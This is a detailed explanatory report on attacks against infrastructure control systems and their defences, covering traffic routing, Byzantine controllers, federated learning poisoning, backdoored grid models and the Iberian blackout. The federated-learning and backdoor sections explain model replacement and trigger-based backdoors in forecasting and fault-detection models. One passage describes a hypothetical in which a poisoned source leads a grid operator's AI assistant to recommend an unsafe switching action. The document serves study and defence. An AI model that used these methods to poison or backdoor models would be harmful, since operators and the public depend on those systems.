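A queue spreads backwards along one road, but false data in a navigation app can redirect traffic across a city because drivers choose their routes from the travel times the app shows. In 2020, someone pulled a cart of 99 phones running Google Maps slowly along a street. The service registered the phones as a traffic jam and directed drivers elsewhere.

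A standard formula for the time *W* that a road takes when it carries *n* vehicles is

*W* = *f*(1 + *b*(*n*/*c*)*ᵖ*)

where *f* is the time on an empty road, *c* is the road's capacity, and *b* and *p* set how quickly congestion builds. Suppose two parallel roads each take 10 minutes when empty and have a capacity of 1,000, with the commonly used values *b* = 0.15 and *p* = 4. If 2,000 drivers split evenly between them, each road takes 11.5 minutes.

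An attacker now adds 10 minutes to the reported time for the first road. Drivers switch to the second road until the app shows about the same time for both. That happens when about 1,600 drivers are on the second road, which then actually takes about 20 minutes. The app also shows 20 minutes for the first road, but the 400 drivers on it take only 10. The average journey rises from 11.5 to 18 minutes.

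The attack is hard to detect because the jam on the second road is real, and road sensors and phones sending accurate data will confirm it. Only the data for the nearly empty road is false.

Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, trained a detector to tell attacks from ordinary traffic jams. They first trained a neural network to attack a simulated road network, then another to detect the attack from recent travel times, then a new attacker to evade that detector, and so on. They penalized the detector for each false alarm so that it would not raise the alarm at every jam.

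In a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 junctions and 76 road links, the most damaging attack the researchers could train increased total travel time by 38 percent with the new detector running. The best alternative detector did 14 percent worse. On a small artificial network, the new detector's advantage was only 4 percent.

The remaining 38 percent looks high partly because the simulated attacker was much stronger than a person with a cart of phones. It knew the position and destination of every vehicle and could increase the reported travel time on any road. The simulation also favored the defender by assuming that one correct alarm ended the attack immediately. After an alarm, a real navigation company would first have to work out which reports were false, or switch to road sensors and historical averages until it did.

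## Controllers that act on what their neighbours report

The traffic signals described so far took their data from vehicles and roadside sensors, but controllers can also take data from one another. In some power networks, each generator adjusts itself using values sent by a few neighbouring generators, and no central computer checks those values. An attacker who takes over one controller can then influence others that never communicate with it directly.

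Researchers call a compromised controller a Byzantine node, a network member that may send any message or take any action because of a fault or an attack. It can send different values to different neighbours, which makes it harder to detect than a broken sensor.

### How one stubborn controller moves the rest

*Distributed Resilient Secondary Control for Microgrids with Attention-based Weights* (Li and Wang, 2024) describes how the power sources in a microgrid cut off from the main grid keep to a common frequency. Each source has a fast local control that lets its frequency drop slightly as its output rises. This keeps the supply stable but leaves the frequency off target. A slower layer, called secondary control, corrects the error. Each controller compares its frequency and its share of the load with its neighbours' and adjusts both towards theirs. Only a few controllers receive the target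 directly, and it reaches the others from neighbour to neighbour.

In the simplest version, each controller repeatedly replaces its value with the average of its own and its neighbours' values. If every controller reports its true value and the network is connected, all the values converge to the same number, which engineers call consensus.

Suppose three controllers all exchange values. Two are honest and start at 50. An attacker controls the third, which always reports 100. After one round of averaging, the honest controllers are both at (50 + 50 + 100)/3, or 66.7. The next two rounds bring them both to 77.8 and then 85.2. Each round removes a third of the remaining gap to 100, so after ten rounds they are above 99.

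The attacker can influence controllers it does not reach directly. Suppose the three form a chain in which controller A receives reports only from B, and B receives them from both A and the attacker. After the first round, B is at 66.7 and A is still at 50. After the second, A is at 58.3, even though it received reports only from an honest neighbour.

The same thing happens in any connected network. Suppose the honest controllers' values have stopped changing and the lowest is below 100. That value is an average that includes the neighbours' values, none of which is lower, so all the neighbours must have the same value. So must their neighbours, and so on along every path, until one reaches the attacker. But the attacker is at 100, so the lowest value must be 100 too. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, point out that one node can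 bring a whole group to a value of its choice by never changing its own.

Microgrids rely on this effect. The target frequency is also a value that never changes, and it is meant to pull every controller towards it. An attacker who reports a constant false value pulls controllers towards that value as well. A controller that receives a target of 50 and a false value of 100, and averages them equally with its own value, settles at 75.

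### Discarding extreme values

LeBlanc and colleagues proposed a filter that each controller can apply without knowing which neighbours are bad or what the rest of the network looks like. The designer first chooses a number *F*, the most bad neighbours that any honest controller should be able to withstand. In each round, a controller then does the following:

1. It sorts the values received from its neighbours.
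2. It discards the *F* highest of those above its own value, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*.
3. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
4. It averages what is left with its own value.

Suppose *F* is 1, four honest controllers start at 48, 50, 52 and 54, an attacker always reports 100, and all five exchange values. The controller at 54 receives 48, 50, 52 and 100. It discards 48 and 100, and averages 50, 52 and its own 54 to get 52. The controllers at 50 and 52 discard the same two values and also move to 52. The controller at 48 receives no value lower than its own, so it discards only the 100 and moves to 51. In later rounds it climbs towards 52 while the others stay at 52. With plain averaging, all four would have moved to 60.8 in the first round and continued towards 100.

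The attacker still has some influence. The average of the four honest starting values is 51, but the group settled at 52. If the attacker had always reported 0, the group would have settled at 50. The filter guarantees only that honest values stay within the range of their starting values. That is enough for sensors that measure the same thing and nearly agree, but less reassuring if honest values differ widely.

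This guarantee holds in any network, as long as no honest controller has more than *F* bad neighbours, but it does not ensure that the controllers agree. Suppose the only two honest controllers have values of 48 and 52, and the attacker reports 0 to the first and 100 to the second. Each discards both values it receives, so neither ever changes its own. Agreement requires a network with enough links in the right places.

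### What sparse networks lack

The condition is called robustness. A network is *r*-robust if, for every two non-overlapping groups of controllers, at least one group contains a controller that receives reports from at least *r* controllers outside that group.

LeBlanc and colleagues proved that a network with at most *F* bad neighbours per honest controller will reach agreement if it is (2*F* + 1)-robust. Up to *F* of the outside values may be false, and the filter may discard another *F*, so at least one honest value from outside still gets through. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) gives the same threshold for Byzantine nodes. With *F* = 1, the condition is 3-robustness, which five controllers that all exchange values meet exactly.

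Controllers connected in a chain can fail to agree if they discard neighbours' values to guard against an attack, even when no attacker is present. Suppose three controllers along a rural power line are at 48, 50 and 52. The middle one discards both its neighbours' values, and each end one discards the only value it receives, so none of them changes its value.

Having many links does not always help either. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, describe a network made of two dense halves, in which each node has exactly one neighbour in the other half. Suppose each half has four controllers, one half at 49 and the other at 51. Every controller has four neighbours, but only one of them disagrees with it, and the filter discards that one, so the halves never agree. Two neighbouring districts could easily have many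 links within each and few between them.

In a 3-robust network, every controller has at least three neighbours. Traffic signals that communicate only with adjacent junctions don't meet this requirement on a rectangular street grid, because each corner signal has only two neighbours. Communication links do not have to follow roads or power lines, but they cost money. A chain of 100 controllers needs 99 links. One way to make a 3-robust network of the same size is to start with five fully connected controllers and link each new one to three existing ones, which takes 10 + 95 × 3 = 295 links.

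Extra links also conflict with the lesson from Poland, where devices that had no need to communicate could reach one another. An operator would have to block all traffic except the exchange of these values between neighbours.

Building a robust network is easier than checking whether an existing one is robust. Zhang and colleagues proved that checking whether an arbitrary network is *r*-robust is coNP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem for controllers that learn together. Each controller compares the messages it receives with information relayed from two links away, and whether a network meets the requirements of this method can be checked efficiently. *Leveraging Diversity for Achieving Resilient Consensus in Sparse Networks* (2019) uses different types of node instead of extra links.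 This would suit networks whose controllers share a weakness, because an attacker who can break into one make of controller may be unable to break into another.

The filter can work even when some links fail intermittently. In a 14-node simulation by LeBlanc and colleagues, about half the links failed at random in nine rounds out of ten, and the honest nodes still reached agreement, but more slowly.

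Li and Wang tested the filter on a simulated microgrid with 17 power sources. Plain averaging failed once some sources began to send false values. The filter worked with up to two bad neighbours per controller, the number the network had enough links to withstand. Their own method, which gives a neighbour less weight the more its past values have differed from the controller's own, also worked with three.

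That method assumes that false values stand out from honest ones. In the test, honest controllers started within the equivalent of 0.5 hertz of the target, and the design assumed that false values would usually be more than about 1.5 hertz away. An attacker who stayed closer to the honest values would violate this assumption.

### Controllers that learn what to tell each other

The consensus methods described above do not use learned models, but researchers are also developing groups of neural networks that learn to cooperate by trial and reward. Designers can let the networks work out what to send and whose messages to use, which is called learned communication. Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found no method that was best for every problem, and listed robustness under realistic conditions among the gaps in research.

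The filter does not carry over easily to these networks. It works because all the controllers are meant to converge on one number, so a value far from the rest is suspicious. Neighbouring traffic signals can have very different queues. If three report short queues and a fourth reports a long one, the fourth may simply be next to a stadium. A learned message may also be a string of numbers with no obvious meaning. Defenders therefore have to look for other signs that a controller has been compromised.

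Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, looked for such signs in simulated street grids with 25 and 100 junctions. A neural network ran the signal at each junction and had learned which neighbours' information to use. After training, Murimi made 10, 20 or 30 percent of the signals Byzantine, using four attacks:

- *Reversed queues*: the signal's information about queues was inverted.
- *Random noise*: its readings contained large random errors.
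- *Fixed phase*: it always gave the green light to the same movements.
- *Coordinated*: several bad signals aimed for the same phase.

The detector used evidence from the signals' behaviour and from the communication model. It sorted traffic conditions into eight types and recorded what each signal did in each type and what it did next. It also measured how far each signal's use of neighbours' information departed from a baseline in which the signal had a 20 percent chance of using each link. A standard program for finding unusual records then ranked the signals by how suspicious they looked.

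Each score below is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen bad signal as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Each cell shows the score for 25 signals, then for 100, averaged over the three proportions of bad signals.

| Evidence used | Reversed queues | Random noise | Fixed phase | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
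| Communication only | 0.72 / 0.33 | 0.54 / 0.35 | 0.29 / 0.34 | 0.32 / 0.34 |
| Behaviour only | 0.59 / 0.50 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.58 / 0.90 | 0.60 / 0.88 |
| Both, as two scores added together | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 0.36 / 0.74 | 0.39 / 0.72 |
| Both, in a single detector | 0.64 / 0.57 | 0.49 / 0.54 | 0.59 / 0.91 | 0.61 / 0.89 |
| Unusual readings only | 0.62 / 0.63 | 0.51 / 0.61 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.38 / 0.71 |

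### Why no single sign of misbehaviour was enough

A signal stuck on one phase does the same thing in heavy and light traffic, so its record of behaviour is unusually simple. Coordinated signals have similarly simple records. A signal with reversed queue data looks more normal because it still changes phases and responds sensibly to the data it receives. Traces of this attack appear in the readings or, on the smaller grid, in how the signal used its neighbours' information.

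Evidence that helps against one attack can mislead the detector in another. The communication evidence scored below 0.5 in the fixed-phase and coordinated attacks on the smaller grid and in all four attacks on the larger one, which means the detector usually ranked bad signals as more trustworthy than honest ones. Adding this score to the behaviour score therefore made detection worse on the larger grid, where the fixed-phase result fell from 0.90 to 0.74.

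Simple checks sometimes did as well as the new detector. On the smaller grid, a check for consistent messages scored 0.74, 0.55 and 0.61 on the three attacks for which Murimi reported a result. These were close to the best scores in the table. Ranking traffic signals by the reward they earned for keeping vehicles moving scored exactly 0.5 throughout. Murimi notes that a poor reward at one junction may reflect congestion that began at another.

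Even a detector with a high score can flag signals that are working properly. The single detector scored highest, at 0.98, on fixed-phase and coordinated attacks when ten of the 100 signals were bad. It flagged ten signals each time, but on average between two and three of them were working properly.

The detector flagged exactly ten because Murimi gave it the number of bad signals. A city would not know this number. If the city assumed ten and there were none, the detector would flag ten honest signals, since some signals always look more unusual than the rest. Murimi left the choice of a realistic alarm threshold to future work.

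Murimi also tested how traffic changed when the remaining signals ignored information from suspect signals. This helped in some conditions, but it did not meet the preset targets in every condition, and it made traffic significantly worse in one random-noise test. Cutting off a suspect might fail for at least two reasons. Its neighbours lose useful information if it is honest, and if it is dishonest, it still controls its own junction and can cause queues that reach the next one. Returning the suspect to a fixed timetable might work better, though Murimi did not test this.

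### Choosing which message to alter

The attacks on Murimi's signals were not timed to do the most harm. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, gave an attacker full knowledge of a group of learned controllers and asked which controller it should deceive, which of that controller's incoming messages it should change, and when.

The method calculates each message's sensitivity, meaning how strongly a small change in that message would push a controller towards a bad decision. Suppose one controller receives two messages with sensitivities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another receives two with sensitivities of 0.6 each. An attacker who can alter only one message would choose the first controller, because 0.9 is the largest single value, but one who can alter two would choose the second, where the total is 1.2 instead of 1.0. The attacker then alters the messages only when their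 total sensitivity passes a threshold.

These results come from games. In one, three players have to reach a chosen place, and in another they hunt prey. The third is a traffic game with up to 20 cars. It is far simpler than Murimi's simulation, because each car can only stop or go along a set route. The new methods made attacks more effective in half of the 30 scenarios tested.

In the larger traffic game, the cars first shared everything they observed. Without an attack, there were 0.14 collisions per game. When one version of the new method altered messages in about half the time steps, collisions rose to 18 per game. An older method of choosing the victim and the moment changed the victim's decision every time it attacked, but collisions rose only to 0.16, presumably because it chose moments when the decision made little difference. A high success rate at changing a model's decisions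 can therefore overstate the danger to the system.

Cars that used short learned messages were much harder to attack. In the same game, the worst attack raised collisions from 0.16 to 0.67. Each learned message was one of four short codes, so the attacker may have had fewer ways to alter it than when cars shared full observations. Some attacks improved performance by pushing players out of poor habits they had learned in training. The study tested only one system with learned communication, and only in games, so it does not show that learned communication is safe for infrastructure.

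An operator who monitors only how well the controllers do their job can also miss damage. Zhu, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, altered what a few cooperating controllers observed in standard benchmark tasks. The group of controllers broke its safety limits more often, but its score on the main task stayed normal. A comparable attack on a voltage controller might push equipment beyond its rating while every customer still has power, so an operator would need to monitor the safety limits separately.

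Zhu and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the extra safety violations. The limit grows in proportion to the size of the false changes but with the square of the number of deceived controllers, so doubling that number could raise the limit about fourfold. This is a reason to stop an attacker from moving between controllers, even if each can be deceived only slightly.

### When deceiving one component is worthwhile

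Many machines contain several learned models and use different ones at different times. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, 2026), a work in progress from November, proposes a way to calculate which deception is most useful to an attacker at each moment. It represents the machine as a set of states with permitted moves between them. For each state, the attacker estimates the chance of forcing a particular move and what the machine would do if left alone. A standard method of planning under uncertainty then finds the attacker's best action in each state.

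The example is a simplified self-driving car that can be stopped, accelerating, keeping its lane, slowing, passing or parking. An attacker who wants the car to stop can show its camera a phantom obstacle, which works if the car is programmed to brake for hazards. If the car is programmed to go around them, it changes lanes and continues, so the attacker has to make every lane look blocked.

An attacker's best choice in one state can depend on sensors that the car is not yet using. Suppose that while the car is keeping its lane, the attacker has an 80 percent chance of making it slow down and the same chance of making it begin to park. The attacker then has a 20 percent chance of making the car stop if it is slowing, and a 60 percent chance if it is parking. Ignoring anything the car might do by itself, the route through parking works 48 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.6) and the route through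 slowing works 16 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.2), so parking is the better choice for the attacker.

If the manufacturer then improves the parking sensors so that the 60 percent falls to 10, the parking route works only 8 percent of the time and the attacker should switch to slowing, which works 16 percent of the time. The attacker's best chance falls from 48 to 16 percent, even though the models that keep the car in its lane are as easy to deceive as before. Improving the parking sensors further would not lower that chance, because the attacker no longer uses that route.

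Choi and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real car or on infrastructure. The method assumes that the attacker knows every state and permitted move, and that the machine acts normally if a deception fails. In practice, a failed deception might instead cause an action that nobody intended. They suggest that designers could make a machine safer by changing its permitted moves, but leave this for later work.

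## Poisoned contributions to a jointly trained model

Most of the attacks described so far give false data to a system that is already running. An attacker can also corrupt a model during training. If several operators train one model together, a single dishonest participant can damage it for all of them.

### How sites train a model together

A forecasting model usually improves with records from more sites, but operators are often unwilling or unable to share them. *Regime-Aware Federated Aggregation (RAFA) for privacy-preserving energy load forecasting* (Abbasi, González Briones and colleagues, 2026) explains that demand data is commercially sensitive and that many countries restrict sending it across borders. Microgrid owners may also fear that raw measurements would reveal weaknesses in their networks, and household readings can show when people are at home.

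Federated learning lets many sites train a shared model without sharing their records. A server sends the current model to every site, and each site trains its copy on its own data. The sites return only the new weights, the numbers that determine a neural network's output. The server averages these and sends the result out for another round. According to a survey cited by Abbasi and colleagues, such systems already operate at every stage of the grid, from generation to consumption.

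If site *i* holds *nᵢ* of the *n* training records and returns the weights *wᵢ*, the new shared model for *k* sites is

*w* = (*n*₁*w*₁ + *n*₂*w*₂ + … + *nₖwₖ*)/*n*

*SecFD-FL* (2026), a scheme for forecasting demand at electric-vehicle charging stations, gives stations with more data more influence over the jointly trained model. If the server relies on each station's own count of its records, a dishonest station could gain influence by overstating that count.

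### How one site can outweigh nine

Suppose ten sites hold equal amounts of data. For one weight, nine honest sites send a change of +1 and the tenth sends a false change of −11. The average is (9 − 11)/10 = −0.2, so the weight moves the wrong way at all ten sites. If the server takes the median instead, the change is +1 and the false value has no effect.

An attacker can also control the result of the averaging. Late in training, honest sites hardly change the model, so their contributions are close to zero. To lower a weight from 4 to 1, an attacker who controls one of ten sites sends a change of −30, which the averaging reduces to −3. Doing this for every weight, which researchers call model replacement, turns the shared model into whatever model the attacker wants.

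Signed messages do not prevent it, because the dishonest site is a legitimate participant with a valid key.

### An experiment with ten microgrids

*Robust Federated-Learning-Based Classifier for Smart Grid Power Quality Disturbances* (Alsabaan, Elsayed and colleagues, 2025) tests such attacks on a neural network that identifies faults in the electricity supply, including voltage dips and distorted waveforms. A microgrid's manager could use the classifications to decide whether to adjust the voltage or start a backup generator. The dataset had 17 types of signal, one of them normal. The researchers divided the training data equally among ten simulated microgrids and trained the model for 80 rounds.

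The table shows how often the finished model identified the signal correctly.

| What the malicious microgrids did | Accuracy with averaging | Accuracy with the median |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all ten honest) | 96% | 96% |
| Four gave their records random labels | 89.9% | 93.4% |
| Four labelled their most unusual records "normal" | 42.7% | 90.9% |
| Labelled unusual records "normal" and used model replacement | 5.9% (one malicious) | 89.1% (four malicious) |

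Random labels did little damage because their errors were inconsistent and the honest majority outweighed them. With model replacement, a single microgrid ruined the model. Its accuracy of 5.9 percent, or one in 17, is what a model would score if it gave the same answer to every signal. Since the attacker had labelled everything "normal", the model was probably reporting no disturbances.

An operator would soon notice that, but a narrower attack would be harder to spot. In another test, a malicious microgrid mislabelled only one type of disturbance, a voltage dip combined with a distorted waveform, which can overheat transformers. The model's accuracy on that type fell from about 96 percent to almost zero, while its accuracy on the others stayed high. Losing one type out of 17 lowers overall accuracy by less than 6 percentage points, so an operator who checked only the overall figure could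 miss the attack. With the median, accuracy on that type stayed at about 93 percent.

These conditions favoured the median. All ten microgrids had random shares of the same dataset, so honest updates were similar and false ones stood out. The attackers also did not try to get past the median. Alsabaan and colleagues rightly argue that an attacker who imitates honest updates has less influence, but that influence can still be considerable.

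### Why a median can fail

Suppose four of ten sites are malicious. The six honest sites send changes of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.4, which have a median of 1. If all four attackers send 0.6, the median of the ten values is 0.7. The model still improves, but more slowly.

Now suppose the honest sites differ more and send −1, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 3. Their median is still 1, but if the four attackers each send −1, the overall median is −0.5 and the model gets worse. A check for extreme values cannot single out the attackers, because an honest site also sent −1.

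Real grids differ widely. In the data that Abbasi and colleagues used, from eight European electricity market zones, average demand in France was 48 percent higher in winter than in summer, because many homes have electric heating. In Spain the difference was 2 percent. France could therefore send an unusual update without any tampering, and taking the median of the updates might discard information needed to forecast French winter demand. These differences can make joint training less accurate even without an attacker. With plain averaging, the average forecast error was 210 megawatts (MW), slightly worse than the 204 MW when the zones trained separately.

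Alsabaan and colleagues suggest grouping similar sites and taking a median within each group. But an attacker needs fewer sites to control a small group. Three malicious sites out of ten are a minority, but they become a majority if they all fall in the same group of five.

Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, found that attacks were especially damaging when small groups of buildings jointly forecast their electricity use and solar output. The attacker trained a neural network to alter a building's training data, within limits, in ways that maximized a surrogate forecaster's errors. In the worst case, this raised the shared model's error by 131 percent. Larger groups, weighted averaging and retraining the model at each building all reduced the damage.

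Other researchers have designed attacks to get past robust averaging. *Stealth by Conformity* (2025) describes an attacker who trains a harmful update while penalising any statistical difference from honest ones. *GuardFed* (2025) explains that natural differences between participants hide such updates, especially when the changes are small.

A related defence, the trimmed mean, discards the highest and lowest values before averaging, much like the filter that controllers can apply to their neighbours' reports. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) tested it on models that recognise handwritten digits. When 15 percent of participants were malicious, the error rate reached 90 percent, no better than guessing among ten digits. Participants added random noise during training to protect their privacy, which probably helped to hide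 the attack. The result may not apply to grid data.

Privacy measures can also prevent the server from using a median. *SecFD-FL* notes that a curious server may be able to reconstruct a site's training records from its update. Secure aggregation prevents this by revealing only the combined total, but the server then cannot compute a median because it cannot see the individual updates. *SecFD-FL* is designed for honest stations and a curious server, so its privacy protection does not defend against poisoning.

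### Judging sites by their results

A server could also weight each site's contribution by how well its model performs. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Multi-Agent Optimization Framework for Cyber-Secure Interconnected Microgrids* (Peivand and Nosratabadi, 2026) simulates four linked microgrids that jointly train a defence against false data injection. The server applies a trimmed mean, then gives more weight to microgrids that run well, detect attacks and raise few false alarms. This reduces the influence of a microgrid that constantly raises alarms, which a median alone would not do.

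However, each microgrid calculates its own score and sends it to the server, so a malicious one could falsely report a good score. The mathematical guarantee that Peivand and Nosratabadi cite also requires fewer than a quarter of the participants to be malicious. With four microgrids, it holds only if none are malicious, although the method may still work in practice against one.

Joint training can make an attack easier, even though each participant supplies only part of the data. According to *Data Poisoning* (2024), joint training reduces the effect of any one bad participant but gives an attacker more places to get in. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) compared jointly trained models with models trained in one place and found that attacks generally succeeded more often against the jointly trained ones.

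### A backdoor that hides faults

An operator can notice poisoning that lowers a model's accuracy more easily than a backdoor, which gives almost no sign until the attacker uses the trigger.

Jean and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems*, planted a backdoor in a model that detects and locates voltage faults in a standard simulated distribution grid with 123 buses. The model compares a snapshot of the grid's readings with written descriptions of possible conditions and picks the closest match.

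A second neural network generates the trigger, which varies with each set of readings. This network is trained to keep its changes to the readings small while still making the model output "no fault". The attacker applies these changes only to records of normal operation and leaves their correct labels alone, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack. The model learns to associate the changes with normal operation. When the attacker later adds a similar change to readings from a real fault, the model classifies them as "no fault".

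The researchers poisoned between 10 and 40 percent of the training data. They judged the attack successful at 10 percent, and it became more effective as the share rose. The model with the backdoor was 84 percent accurate on unaltered readings, compared with 87 percent without it. An operator who had never seen a clean version of the model would have little reason to suspect that accuracy had dropped.

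The attacker in this study needs a lot of access. They have to alter training data, receive feedback on the model's errors during training, and later alter live readings. Jean and Kuniyilh did not test any defences or simulate what a hidden fault would do to the grid.

### A backdoor in the forecast

Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, did measure how their attack, GridTroj, affects operations. GridTroj targets the forecasts of local resources, such as solar and wind power, that a distribution network operator uses to plan the next day. The attacker can see the inputs and outputs of both the forecasting model and the planning software, but not how the forecasting model works inside.

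The attacker looks for the false forecast that would do the most harm. GridTroj starts from real past days that would have led to bad decisions and adjusts them within physical limits so that the forecast looks believable. The attacker then adds training records in which a small disturbance in past readings, the trigger, leads to that forecast. When the input covers three days of past readings, the trigger typically appears once in each day. GridTroj altered three of the seven variables in the data. Chen and colleagues do not state what share of the training records they poisoned, although they criticise an earlier method for using 50 percent.

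Without the trigger, the backdoored model was nearly as accurate as a normal one. On a 33-bus network, its average squared error was 0.050, compared with 0.046 for the normal model. Two anomaly detectors did little better than chance at recognising the poisoned data.

The researchers then let planning software act on the forecasts and compared the results with those of a perfect plan. The table gives averages over networks of 13, 33, 69 and 123 buses. The first two columns of figures show how much worse the results were than the perfect plan's, and the last two show how often voltages went more than 5 percent above or below their normal value.

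| Task | Excess, normal model | Excess, triggered backdoor | Voltage violations, normal model | Voltage violations, triggered backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling voltage | 11.0% | 87.3% | 0.12% | 0.80% |
| Scheduling power at lowest cost | 1.3% | 18.5% | 0.07% | 0.28% |
| Both, plus vehicle charging | 3.1% | 27.8% | 0.14% | 0.48% |

The attack was expensive for the operator, but voltages stayed within limits more than 99 percent of the time on average. In one example on the 33-bus network, the false forecast overestimated solar power, so the batteries did not store enough energy beforehand. The network then had to buy electricity at peak prices and interrupt vehicle charging in the evening. When the researchers assumed that the operator could not reduce charging at short notice, the software found no workable plan.

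As with altered weather inputs, the largest forecast error was not necessarily the most harmful. Removing the part of GridTroj that plans for operational harm reduced the excess in the combined task from 27.8 to 17.7 percent.

### One supplier, many operators

An operator can receive a poisoned model without taking part in joint training, by buying one from a supplier. If an attacker plants a backdoor in the supplier's product, every utility that buys it has the same weakness.

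The buyer is also in a weaker position than a server that combines ten sites' updates, because the server can compare each contribution with the others, while the buyer has only one finished model. A second model from an unrelated supplier would provide a comparison, at extra cost.

Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed the security of frontier AI (large general-purpose systems such as language models) in critical infrastructure. They warn that a single compromise at a supplier could affect many operators that use the same model, software library, document collection or update service. In one of their scenarios, an attacker corrupts a source that a grid operator's AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action during an emergency. The operator accepts the advice because it looks like normal procedure.

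That scenario is hypothetical. The review also describes a longer chain, in which a poisoned forecast leads to bad instructions for power stations, protective relays trip and several systems fail. Thapa and colleagues acknowledge that evidence of such spread is sparse. Of the 226 sources they kept after screening, 23 dealt with failures crossing between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence.

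Simulations have shown that one participant can ruin a jointly trained grid model and that a triggered backdoor can raise an operator's costs. Neither backdoor study examined whether the damage could cause cascading failures or tested one supplier's model at several utilities. Both tested attacks on specialised grid models, so their results are weak evidence of how easily someone could plant a backdoor in a large language model.

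Thapa and colleagues recommend that operators keep an inventory of the models and data they depend on, verify where each came from and be able to return quickly to an earlier version. Tools for making these inventories are still immature. A supplier's signature can show that nobody changed a model after its release, but not whether someone planted a backdoor during training. The researchers therefore also recommend testing how a model behaves, monitoring it in use and limiting what it can do without human approval.

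### Why removing the weak node is not enough

Disconnecting a site that sends poisoned updates only prevents further ones, because the earlier updates have already changed the model's weights. If a device sends false live readings instead, the model works normally again once an operator disconnects the device.

Suppose a site begins sending poisoned updates in round 30 and the operators discover this after round 80. To remove the site's influence completely, they can return to the model saved after round 29 and repeat rounds 30 to 80 without that site. This works only if they kept that version and know when the attack began, because any later version would still contain the effects of the poisoned updates.

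Researchers are looking for less demanding remedies. *Securing One-Class Federated Learning Classifiers Against Trojan Attacks in Smart Grid* (2025) uses machine unlearning, which trains a model further to remove the influence of particular data. The method relies on honest participants having data similar to the attacker's. Sievers and colleagues tested retraining at each site, which may also reduce the effect of poisoning, although they found backdoors especially hard to detect.

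Disconnecting the device that supplied the poisoned data may stop the attacker from triggering a backdoor, but another compromised device could send the trigger later. Sievers and colleagues note that a trigger can also be a time, such as particular hours of the day. The backdoor would then activate without a compromised device or any further action by the attacker.

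## Failures that cross between electricity, water and transport

Most of the attacks described so far stay within one kind of network. But pumps, trains and mobile phone masts run on electricity, and power companies need working telephones to restart a grid. The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, though not a cyberattack, is good evidence of how a failure in one network spreads to others and how long backup supplies can delay that spread.

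### How the voltage rose

At 12:33 p.m. Spanish time, more than 50 million people lost power. An investigation by 49 experts found that this was the first blackout in Europe caused by overvoltage, according to the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. A separate Spanish government inquiry, which included national security analysts, found no indications of sabotage by foreign actors, according to the Irish Examiner's *Spain says blackout caused by multiple technical factors*.

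Grid operators control voltage with reactive power, which delivers no energy. Equipment can raise the voltage by supplying reactive power or lower it by absorbing some. A long line that carries little current supplies reactive power, so voltages tend to rise when lines are lightly loaded.

In the half hour before the blackout, power and voltage on the grid began to swing. Operators calmed the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, but this left the lines more lightly loaded and raised the voltage. Many wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output. If a plant like this absorbs 20 units while producing 100 megawatts (MW), it absorbs only 10 when its output falls to 50 MW, and the voltage rises.

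Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from the final report:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 | Voltages began to rise as large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada tripped, disconnecting 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnected, a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several regions disconnected, a loss of 928 MW |
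| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France tripped |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected |

This was a cascade, because each disconnection removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage at the next plant. Many plants also shared a weakness in that their protective equipment was set to disconnect them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected at once instead of waiting for a brief peak to pass. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the 400-kilovolt grid was at 417.9 kilovolts when the Granada transformer tripped, below Spain's upper limit of 435 kilovolts.

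Operators had equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to connect it by hand. At 12:32 about 58 percent of its capacity was in use, and they had no time to connect the rest.

In Spain, automatic load shedding worked as designed but did not help. Cutting off some customers relieved the overloaded lines in the earlier three-line example, but the Spanish lines were carrying too little power, and customers' equipment had been absorbing some of the reactive power. Disconnecting customers therefore could not bring the voltage down.

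### What stopped, and how long the backups lasted

Electric trains stopped immediately because they carry no stored energy. According to the encyclopedia article *2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, the Spanish operator Renfe said all its trains had halted, and rescuers helped about 35,000 stranded rail and metro passengers. In Portugal, 93 trains stopped, and more would have stopped without a rail strike that day. Review Energy's *Portugal’s critical sectors adopt renewable solutions in post-blackout recovery* reports that Lisbon airport cancelled 348 flights even though air traffic control kept working. Portugal's transport regulator has recommended putting batteries on trains so that crews can evacuate passengers safely.

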